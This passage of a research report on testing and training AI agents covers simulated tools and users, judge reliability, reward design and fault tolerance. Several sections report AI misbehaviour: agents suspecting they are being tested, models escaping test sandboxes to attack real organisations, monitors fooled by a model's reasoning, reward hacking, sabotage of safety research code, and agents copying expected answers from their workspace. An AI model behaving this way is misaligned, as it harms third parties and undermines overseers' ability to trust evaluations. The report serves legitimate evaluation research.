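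The protection had drawbacks. The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when the test disrupted saving, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. For a payment, stopping may still be better than guessing. If the check can't establish what happened, the agent should tell the customer and pass the case to a person.

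These figures describe the software rather than a model's judgement, because Xu replayed 96 model responses collected in advance and no model chose whether to retry. The same cases also recur across trials, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with hundreds of independent cases.

Tests can reward agents for retrying in ways that would be unsafe in real use. In ReliabilityBench, Bench2Robust and the published pseudocode from Rabanser and colleagues, a call that times out never runs. Retrying is therefore always safe in these tests, so an agent that would charge real customers twice gets full marks. Woo and colleagues' guidance that a retry should succeed after a temporary error carries the same risk, and they restrict it to calls that are safe to repeat.

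To test the payment case, an evaluator has to let the charge go through and withhold the reply in some runs, and keep the request from reaching the payment service in others. The evaluator should then count the charges in the service's record. Checking only the final state may miss a repeated action, since making the same update to a ticket twice leaves it the same as making it once.

### Do larger or reasoning models cope better?

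The studies give different answers on size, but they also tested different things:

| Study | Faults | Models | Measure | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Mostly temporary, reaching about 2% of calls | 15 from three companies | Ratio of success rates | Larger models generally more robust |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly permanent, on every call | gpt-oss-20B and 120B | Judge's score and unfinished runs | No difference detected |
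| Chen and colleagues | Up to 40% of calls, tasks still possible | Seven, including four sizes of Qwen3 | Success rates | Varies by task |

The title of the MCP study claims that scale does not bring fault tolerance, but the study's evidence is too weak to establish this. The two models' estimated difference in the share of the score they kept was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a large advantage. The larger model finished fewer runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but its finished runs scored higher (3.68 against 3.26). If unfinished runs count as zero, the averages are about 3.35 for the larger model and 3.12 for the smaller. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that agents met were temporary or intermittent, and a better model has little opportunity to show that it recovers well when no tool works at all.

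Bench2Robust offers a better comparison, because it includes four sizes of one model family on tasks that remained possible. These are the fault ratios calculated from its success rates:

| Model | Shop requests (473 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) | Function calling (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
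| Qwen3-235B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The ratio rises with size on the shop requests, falls on telecom and shows no clear trend on function calling. The shop figures deserve the most weight because all four models started from similar success rates, completing 67% to 73% of those tasks without faults. On telecom, the three smaller models completed only about a fifth to a quarter of tasks without faults, which inflates their ratios. Size therefore probably helps when the agent can still finish the task, but the 4B model was a reasoning version, so the four models differ in more than size.

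Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than other models, but Xu and colleagues cite earlier results in which explicit reasoning made agents less robust, because they accepted a corrupted response and built a fluent argument on it. Both findings could be true, since reasoning may help an agent respond to a visible error and also help it make sense of a false value that it should have doubted. An evaluator could test this by running one model with and without reasoning on the same tasks, first with error messages and then with plausible false values.

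## Whether simulated tools give a fair test

Most of the tests described so far use simulated tools and customers. Their results carry over to real use only if the simulations respond much as real tools and customers would, and if the agent treats them as real.

### Ways to supply a tool response

| Source | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Live service | Real responses and real faults | The service changes between runs, so two agents may face different tasks |
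| Recorded responses | The same for every agent | There is no recording for a call that nobody made before |
| Coded sandbox | Reads reflect the agent's earlier writes | It covers only what its programmers expected |
| Model playing the tool | Can answer any call | It may contradict itself or accept a call that the real service would reject |

Suppose an evaluator has recorded the invented airline's flight search for 4 May, and an agent also checks 5 May. If the software returns an error, it penalises the agent for a reasonable step. If it returns the closest recording, the agent gets flights for the wrong date, a fault the evaluator didn't mean to inject.

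A coded sandbox avoids this by calculating each response from a stored database. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that such sandboxes are cheaper and faster than live services, but building a reliable one usually takes a lot of manual work. Their error messages may also be too simple, which matters because an error's wording affects what the agent does next. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with real ones by working out the state behind each recorded real call, loading it into the simulation and repeating the call, so that any difference comes from the tool's logic and not from missing data. The study's baseline simulation returned generic errors where the real servers gave specific codes.

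Using a model to simulate the tool takes less programming, but the model can lose track of the state. It might confirm a move to flight 164, then show the booking still on flight 118 at the next look-up. An agent that honestly told the customer about the conflict could fail the task. *Gecko* (2026) adds separate components that check each call's arguments and keep track of the state. Its checker caught every call with faulty syntax, but only 63% to 71% of calls whose arguments were correctly formatted but had the wrong meaning. The calls it missed could receive realistic responses even though they made no sense.

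*EnvSimBench* (2026) points out that earlier work on tools simulated by models never measured how faithful the simulation was. It uses labels that a program has verified, because one model's approval of another's simulation is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

### Simulated users who help too much

A simulated customer can spoil a test by being too helpful. If the airline's customer opens with "I'm happy to pay the extra $45", the evaluator can't tell from the run whether the agent would have asked. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites findings that simulated users are over-cooperative on τ-bench and that the choice of simulator changes agents' success rates.

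*ARGUS* (2026) counts successful runs in which the simulated user broke at least one rule for its behaviour, for instance by revealing key information too early or giving in when the agent struggled. These made up 48.1% to 60.6% of successes with existing simulators and 33.6% with the paper's own. Not every broken rule helps the agent, so the share of undeserved successes is probably lower.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, had a person check the simulated user. In the Apple benchmark's 258 tasks, GPT-5.4 plays a user who sends the agent pictures, such as product photographs, and the agent acts on them with up to 511 tools. One annotator read 100 runs and found the user's behaviour plausible in 90. The standard was lenient, since a user who sounded slightly unnatural or ended the conversation early over a perceived mistake still passed. The 95% interval for the share of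 implausible runs is about 5% to 18%.

A model judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also assessed the simulated user:

| | Judge: plausible | Judge: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Person: plausible | 73 | 17 |
| Person: failed | 6 | 4 |

They agreed on 77 runs, fewer than the 90 that a judge passing every user would have matched. Kappa was only 0.14.

This weakens another of the study's checks. Ma and colleagues removed every run in which the judge had marked the user as failing, and report that the ranking of agents stayed the same. It changed only slightly, with two Qwen models 0.4 points apart swapping places and a tie between GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 at 41.5% becoming 45.8% against 41.3%. But in the human-checked sample, 17 of the judge's 21 flags were wrong, and it missed six of the ten real failures. If it did no better elsewhere, most of the removed runs had nothing wrong with the user, and most of the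 runs in which the user did fail stayed in.

Ma and colleagues also found that agents with lower success rates had more user failures (a correlation of 0.81), and concluded that weak agents confuse the simulated user. This is plausible, because the same model played the user for every agent, but the correlation doesn't show whether the agent or the user went wrong first in a given run.

### Clean tests and messier conditions

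Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, a paper originally titled *When Simulation Lies*, measured how much accuracy falls when a test includes problems that people have met in real use. They took 199 single-request tasks from five existing tests and made 22 kinds of change, each based on a bug report or a published study. They ran 21 models, most of them small open ones:

| What changed | Example | Typical fall in accuracy | Fall for OpenAI's o4-mini |
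|---|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points | 5 points |
| The tools on offer | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points | 16 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | A misleading name or description | About 40 points | 33 points |
| The result of the first call | A timeout or server error | About 30 points | 28 points |

Larger models didn't reliably do better. When the first call failed, accuracy fell by 29 points for Qwen3-8B and 38 for Qwen3-32B.

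The study never used live tools, so these figures don't measure the gap between simulation and reality. They show which tool problems a clean test leaves out and how much each could affect accuracy. The actual effect depends on how often the problem occurs. The test made the first call fail every time, but if a company's tool fails on 2% of requests and accuracy drops by 30 points on those, average accuracy falls by only 0.6 points.

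The scoring also exaggerates some of the damage. After a failed first call, a model earned credit only by calling the right tool again, even if the error was a refusal of access. Stopping and telling the user scored zero, though that is often the better response to a refusal. For one small model, 47% of the failures after such errors were replies with no tool call, and many of these replies suggested that the user try again later.

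### Agents that suspect a test

An agent's score can rise or fall if it decides the customer is fictional. It may skip the question about the $45 because nobody will really pay, or it may take more care than usual because it expects to be graded.

Developers have known about the problem for some time. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI later added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

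The warning applies to one of OpenAI's results. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may well respect limits better, but a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would also score 0%.

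Small defects can reveal a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that look after a simulated crew. In early runs, the agents noticed that equipment readings were zero because the machinery had never run, and that timestamps counted from the start of the simulation. Crew members also briefly vanished from their compartments. The researchers fixed these faults and ran the equipment for 24 simulated hours before each test. In 672 later runs, the agents used "simulation" or a related word in only three reports, and in none of those did they claim to be in one. This is an improvement, though an agent can suspect a simulation without mentioning it.

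### Real systems taken for a simulation

The opposite mistake happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The prompts told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its past test runs and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Anthropic explained that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company.

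Anthropic revised this account in September, after it had found the fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic now considered the behaviour misaligned, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

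### Testing the stated belief

If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should stop it. To test whether this belief explained the actions, the investigators replayed the runs many times from chosen steps with edited evidence. A model-based grader counted how often the model still took the action in question.

| Model | What the investigators added or changed | Continued without the edit | Continued with it |
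|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Details typical of a real system | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | An explicit line saying the host was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
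| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note to the model prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | An opening line in its reasoning saying the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model mostly described its surroundings as simulated. In the replays, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time. Realistic details raised this to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often.

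Belief still mattered, because the explicit line stopped the upload. Even then, in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. The results fit a model that would stop only if it was nearly certain of real harm, when a serious possibility should have been enough.

Another test asked separate copies of Mythos 5 to judge each tool response from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had called 72% of what it saw part of the simulation and had identified real evidence only three times. It could evidently recognise the signs but interpreted them differently during the task.

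For Opus 4.7, the edits pointed to a different explanation. The model had already written that its target was a real company, and more evidence of that did not change its behavior. It stopped when the evidence showed that it lacked permission. Making test targets look more real would therefore not have fixed the problem.

Replays of the internal research model's run gave less reason for optimism than there was in July. In the original run, the model stopped after recognising a real company. When the investigators restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the reassuring ending was probably luck. When they inserted a line into its reasoning saying that the target was real, it stopped 100% of the time. Inserting any text might have an effect, so they also tried a neutral opening line as a control, which raised the stopping rate to only 14%.

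The position of an edit matters too. A reminder of the permitted scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. An evaluator who tested the reminder only at the end might overestimate how well it would work at the start of a long task.

In replays that ran for several steps, a Claude model simulated the tools, and its responses may have been unrealistic. The record also contained the tested model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited versions more than the absolute rates, because any consistent bias in the grader affects both versions.

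### Why a new simulation couldn't settle it

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran models through it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models look better, but the test can't show how often they would act this way against real systems. A model wrote the messages from people in the scenario, and Anthropic suggests they may have sounded model-written, which could have given the simulation away.

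The same reasoning can mislead a judge. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody could be harmed. When the monitor was not shown the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the case of the internal research model, where the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had described it. Evaluators can therefore learn more by running a judge both with and without the agent's reasoning.

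AISI had a related incident in July, but in that case the internet access was deliberate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

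AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, which may be why it went out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. A model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and picks out an unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them and measures how often the behaviour still occurs, usually over 5 to 15 experiments. A separate judge reviews the result. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

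In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. This is much better evidence that the names caused the error than the model's own explanation would be.

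The study labels a claim that an edit matters true if the behaviour's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed by at most 15. It drops the cases in between, which avoids many wrong labels, because chance alone can produce a difference of about 25 points with 30 responses on each side.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't improve the predictions. One of them, the natural-language autoencoder, turns that activity into text. Anthropic had used such a tool on Mythos 5 and found weak signs of doubts that the model hadn't written down. The two models in the main experiments were much smaller than Mythos 5, and most of the prompts came from ordinary chats, so the tools may do better elsewhere. For now, the edited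 replays are stronger evidence for Anthropic's case than the readings of internal activity.

### Checking a simulation before relying on it

- Repeat a sample of real calls in the simulation from the same starting state, including calls that fail, and compare the responses. Make a write and then two look-ups, to see whether the state stays consistent.
- Have people read the simulated user's side of some successful and some failed runs, and count how often it volunteered an answer or gave in too easily. Then run part of the test with a different model as the user.
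- Look for giveaways such as empty histories, impossible dates and customers who all write alike. Asking a separate model what looks artificial may find more, but the question itself invites suspicion, so real records should be mixed in as a control.
- Search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, and report the results with and without those runs. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. A better test is to edit one response to look more or less real and see whether the agent's actions change.
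- Give the agent a legitimate way to stop. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task if the environment had failed, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target.
- Confirm from inside the sandbox that the agent can't reach outside systems, and state which systems are in scope. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an action while the run is still going.

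## Using trajectory judges as a reward in training

Developers use trajectory judges to train agents in two ways. They can have an agent attempt many tasks, keep the runs that a judge passes, and train a model to imitate those runs. Or they can use the judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of checking the final database.

A judge's errors do more damage in training than in evaluation. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall success rate even if some verdicts are wrong. Training uses each verdict, so every failed run the judge approves becomes an example to follow. In reinforcement learning, the agent then produces more runs like it, which can raise the judge's false positive rate even though the judge hasn't changed.

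### Selecting runs to imitate

Suppose an agent really succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a developer keeps every run that a judge passes. With the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on web agents, the developer would keep these runs:

| Judge and source of its error rates | FPR | FNR | Successes kept | Failures kept | Share that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o (140 Microsoft runs) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 76 | 405 | 16% |
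| Universal Verifier (140 Microsoft runs) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 68 | 9 | 88% |
| Universal Verifier (106 Browserbase runs) | 0.08 | 0.31 | 69 | 72 | 49% |

Using the Microsoft error rates, WebVoyager's judge keeps eight more successful runs than the Universal Verifier, but also 396 more failed ones. A model trained to imitate that judge's selections would learn mostly from failed runs.

Selecting the runs a judge approves multiplies the odds that a run is a real success by (1 − FNR) / FPR. From starting odds of 1 to 9, WebVoyager's judge multiplies them by only 1.7, and the Universal Verifier by 68 or 8.6, depending on the error rates. When successes are rare, false approvals matter much more than missed successes. If the Universal Verifier in the second row missed 64% of successes instead of 32%, the share of real successes among approved runs would fall only from 88% to 80%. If it approved 10%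 of failures instead of 1%, the share would fall to 43%.

The 88% is also uncertain. The published figures imply that about 60 of the 140 runs were failures, so a false-approval rate of 1% means about one wrong approval at most. One error in 60 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, which would lower the share from 88% to 46%, close to the result in the third row.

A strict judge has drawbacks too. The one in the second row keeps 77 runs in 1,000, so collecting 1,000 examples takes about 13,000 runs. It may also miss some kinds of success more than others. The GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench recognised far fewer successes among long runs than among short ones, so a developer who selected training data with such a judge would train the agent mainly on short tasks. A strict judge is usually the better choice when runs are easy to generate, provided someone checks which successes it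 misses. VeriCUA's abstentions serve the same purpose as strictness by keeping runs with inconclusive evidence out of the training data.

A successful run may still be a poor example of what the developer wants to teach. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) took failed runs by a research agent, had a stronger model rewrite one decision in each, and let the agent continue. In 100 failed visual search runs, the agent succeeded 23% of the time after a rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11% when it continued without one, so nearly half of the successes after a rewrite would probably have happened anyway. The researchers keep a rewritten decision for imitation only if the agent goes on to succeed and a separate judge finds that the rewrite helped.

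### Rewarding endings or steps

Researchers first compared rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps in mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers to school problems as feedback on every step, and needed less labelling. But models trained only with feedback on final answers more often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps. A model trained on step labels picked a right solution from many candidates for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only with feedback on final answers.

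The argument for rewarding individual steps is stronger for agents because their runs are longer. *Screenshots or Tools?* rewarded only the outcome and attributes its disappointing results to giving a single +1 or −1 for up to 50 steps. The agent also never used some of the harder tools successfully, so training had no successful calls to those tools to reinforce.

The results for tool-using agents are mixed. Modecrua and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on τ-bench's airline and tested it on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four runs of each:

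| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward, ordinary GRPO | 54.0% |
| Outcome reward, multi-turn version of GRPO | 68.0% |
| Rewards for each turn, set by intuition | 54.0% |
| Rewards for each turn, calibrated on past runs | 69.5% |

The intuitive scheme gave 1 point for a call that matched the expected solution, 0.3 for any look-up and 0.1 for any other write. Training with this scheme made the agent worse than before. Modecrua and colleagues then checked how often each kind of turn occurred in successful and failed runs. Look-ups were equally common in both, so the calibrated scheme gives them no points. It also deducts 0.1 for an unexpected write.

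The calibrated rewards beat the outcome reward by 1.5 points, or three runs in 200, which could easily be chance. Even the 14-point gap between the outcome reward and the intuitive scheme is hard to interpret. The researchers attribute 70% of it to a difference in the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model. The two outcome-reward training runs in the table also differ by 14 points, although both rewarded only the ending.

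Calibrating step rewards on outcomes can also leave required steps unrewarded. Run B in the first section changed a flight without reading the policy or asking for consent, and still reached the right final state. If the policy permits most changes, reading it will hardly be more common in successful runs, so a calibrated scheme will give it no reward. To teach the agent to ask before charging, the developer has to base the reward on the rule that requires asking, whether or not asking predicts success.

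The exact reward formula can matter as much as the decision to reward steps. *ASTRA* (2026) tested rewards based on recall (the share of the required work the agent did) and precision (the share of its calls that were useful). Agents rewarded for recall alone made more and more tool calls, while those rewarded for precision alone made too few, and training collapsed in both cases. Rewarding F1, which combines the two, kept training stable.

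A judge that scores steps can create a similar incentive by accident. Fan and colleagues found that judges tend to call neutral steps useful, so an agent could earn credit by making many harmless look-ups.

*Dr.Credit* (2026) describes the standard way to train with rubrics, in which a judge scores the final answer on each criterion and the weighted average becomes the reward. This reward is more informative than a pass or fail, but every turn in the run still gets the same advantage. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), tool-using agents of both model sizes did better with rubric rewards than with a general quality score, according to a judge not used in training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that search agents with 8 billion parameters outperformed rivals after training on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, about a tenth as many as the rivals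 used. One version led by 2.9 points on a test of local search. That study compared complete systems, so the rubrics may not explain the whole lead.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation, without doing the intended task. The way advantages are calculated reinforces it most on hard tasks. If the judge approves only one of an agent's eight runs at a task, that run gets an advantage of +2.47, whereas if it approves six, each gets +0.54. One false approval among seven failures therefore has over four times the influence of a normal success on an easy task.

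Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a small model that answered mathematics problems and whose only reward came from a judge. Some judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The model didn't learn to exploit this within 300 steps of ordinary training, because it almost never wrote such things. The researchers therefore planted 14 such patterns in the model's earlier training data. It then learned to exploit a judge in 12 of 21 training runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

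The pattern the model would exploit first was predictable from two rates multiplied together: how often the model wrote the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.2% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one reward every two steps. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12 cases, while the pattern most likely to fool the judge came first in only six.

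A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it as a reward. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three training runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. Developers should therefore also test a trajectory judge on deliberately bad runs before using it as a reward, such as a run in which an airline agent calls no tools but says it has changed the booking.

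A judge's subtler preferences can do more harm than obvious loopholes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding half a point whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praise for itself, so they could track the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight experiments, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training on health questions with the unbiased judge raised one model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training the same starting model with the judge biased towards self-praise lowered its score to 36.1. The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short trial may end before it appears.

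Both studies involved written answers, not tool use. Agents that use tools can also exploit a reward by performing the rewarded steps without relying on the results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer from what they already know. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking. If a developer rewards the airline agent for fetching the policy before each change, the agent may learn to fetch the policy and ignore it. A judge could easily miss this without a test that alters the policy.

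Models can also exploit rewards that come from a program. In a November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, Anthropic gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats could work. One cheat ended the program early with a signal that the test software counted as a pass. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in chats, but much of the problem remained in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there largely prevented the wider effects, although it kept cheating. Developers therefore need to check for harmful behaviour outside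 the tasks that the reward covers.

Some methods reduce false approvals during training. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a system that accepts a run only if the judge approves it on each of several queries. If the errors were independent, requiring three unanimous votes would cut a false positive rate of 0.45 to 0.09, but it would also raise the share of successful runs rejected from 24% to 56%. A model tends to repeat its mistakes across queries, so the real improvement would be smaller. Another system keeps retraining the judge on the current agent's runs. The survey describes keeping a judge reliable through long training as an open problem.

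### Training with faulty tools

Ordinary reinforcement learning may already help agents recover from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model before and after such training on the same 191 unfinished runs, each containing a failed tool call. The model corrected the call 27.2% of the time before training and 41.4% after. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) trains recovery explicitly by adding feedback to the agent's own failed calls and having the agent try again from there. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

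Other researchers add faults to the training runs. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models attempt each simulated service task 64 times and disturbed up to half of the runs. In some, the user was vague, changed their mind or added irrelevant details. In others, tool responses contained errors, missing parts, false information or padding. Training began with clean runs, and the software added more and harder disturbances whenever the agent did nearly as well with them as without them.

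The researchers calculated advantages separately for clean and disturbed runs. Suppose three of four clean runs succeed but only one of four disturbed runs does. If all eight runs were in one group, each success would get an advantage of +0.94. In separate groups, a clean success gets +0.5 and a disturbed one gets +1.5, so recovering from a fault gets a larger advantage than completing a clean run.

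These are the average success rates for Qwen3-8B. The middle column uses the same training algorithm without disturbances:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on clean runs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, disturbed | 24.1% | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Airline, disturbed | 23.0% | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| Food delivery, disturbed | 11.8% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Shop, clean | 35.3% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Airline, clean | 27.0% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
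| Food delivery, clean | 13.8% | 21.3% | 22.3% |

Mixing clean and disturbed runs was essential. When every training run had disturbances, the model succeeded on only 13.3% of disturbed delivery tasks, fewer than after training on clean runs. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a smaller model coped with random failures in up to 5% of its tool calls during training, but learned noticeably less well at 10%.

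These gains don't show that agents learn to handle unfamiliar faults. The disturbed test tasks contain the same broad kinds of problem as the training runs, and several of the same researchers built that test. Chen and colleagues' Bench2Robust kept some shop tasks out of training, but apparently tested them with the same kinds of fault used in training. On those tasks, training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate with faults from 20.1% to 26.4% and left its success rate without faults unchanged. The gain was only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on function calling, and there was no clear gain on telecom tasks.

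The best test of unseen faults comes from Zhou and colleagues. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool names, but never on a call that failed. They then made the first call fail:

| Training | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy after a failed call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

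The second column follows from the published falls in accuracy. The study emphasises a gain of about nine points over training on clean examples, but clean training had made the model worse at recovering, and the gain over the untrained model is only about four points. The test also gave credit only for calling a tool again. Training on the altered examples made the model more persistent. Failures in which it gave up and replied in words fell from 380 to 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to 462.

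Training agents only to persist is questionable. Bench2Robust includes training tasks that the agent can't complete because every useful tool is blocked, but its reward gives nothing extra for stopping and saying so. The researchers feared that such a reward would teach agents to give up too early, though they acknowledge that training for persistence could lead to excessive retries against real services. Anthropic blamed persistence for most of the unintended actions on real websites described earlier. A safer reward would give full marks for an honest report when the task is impossible, which a developer who injects the fault would know.

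### Keeping a judge out of training

After training, an agent may score higher with the judge that supplied its reward either because it improved or because it learned to produce failed runs that the judge passes. Suppose an agent starts with a true success rate of 10%, and WebVoyager's judge, with the error rates in the first row of the selection table, passes 48% of its runs. After training, the judge passes 70%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the correction formula gives a true rate of (0.70 − 0.45) / 0.31, or 81%. But the true rate could still be 10% if the false positive rate has risen from 45% to 69%. The judge's pass rate is the same in both cases, but people who labelled 100 random runs would find about 81 successes in the first and about 10 in the second.

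Developers can run a cheaper check throughout training by scoring the agent with a second judge that plays no part in it. *Learning to Act under Noise* used a trained Qwen model to compute the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the test results. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, two of the methods earned slightly less reward during training than the others but did better according to the outside judge, so a developer who chose by training reward would have picked a worse agent.

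The second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions using a judge that favoured self-praise. The model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after unbiased training. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after unbiased training. Choosing a judge from a different company may not be enough, so it helps if the second judge also uses different evidence, such as the final database.

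A judge may also be unable to detect reward hacking from the trajectory. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the run and the original result, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. To settle such cases, people used the grader's code and records of what happened on the computer as well as the transcript.

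People should label a random sample of the trained agent's runs. They should also read some of the runs with the highest rewards, where exploitation is most likely to show, but leave these out of the estimated success rate. If developers use the second judge or the human sample to choose between versions of the agent, they need fresh labels for the final result, because repeated selection favours versions that happen to do well on that check.

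Impossible tasks provide a further check that needs no labelling. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes systems that repeatedly revise an agent and keep the changes that score well. One revision raised the judge's score only by changing the wording, and the agent found defects no more precisely than before. Other agents read the expected answers from files left in their workspace. The test happened to include a case that no honest agent could pass, and the researchers discovered the cheating because those agents passed it.
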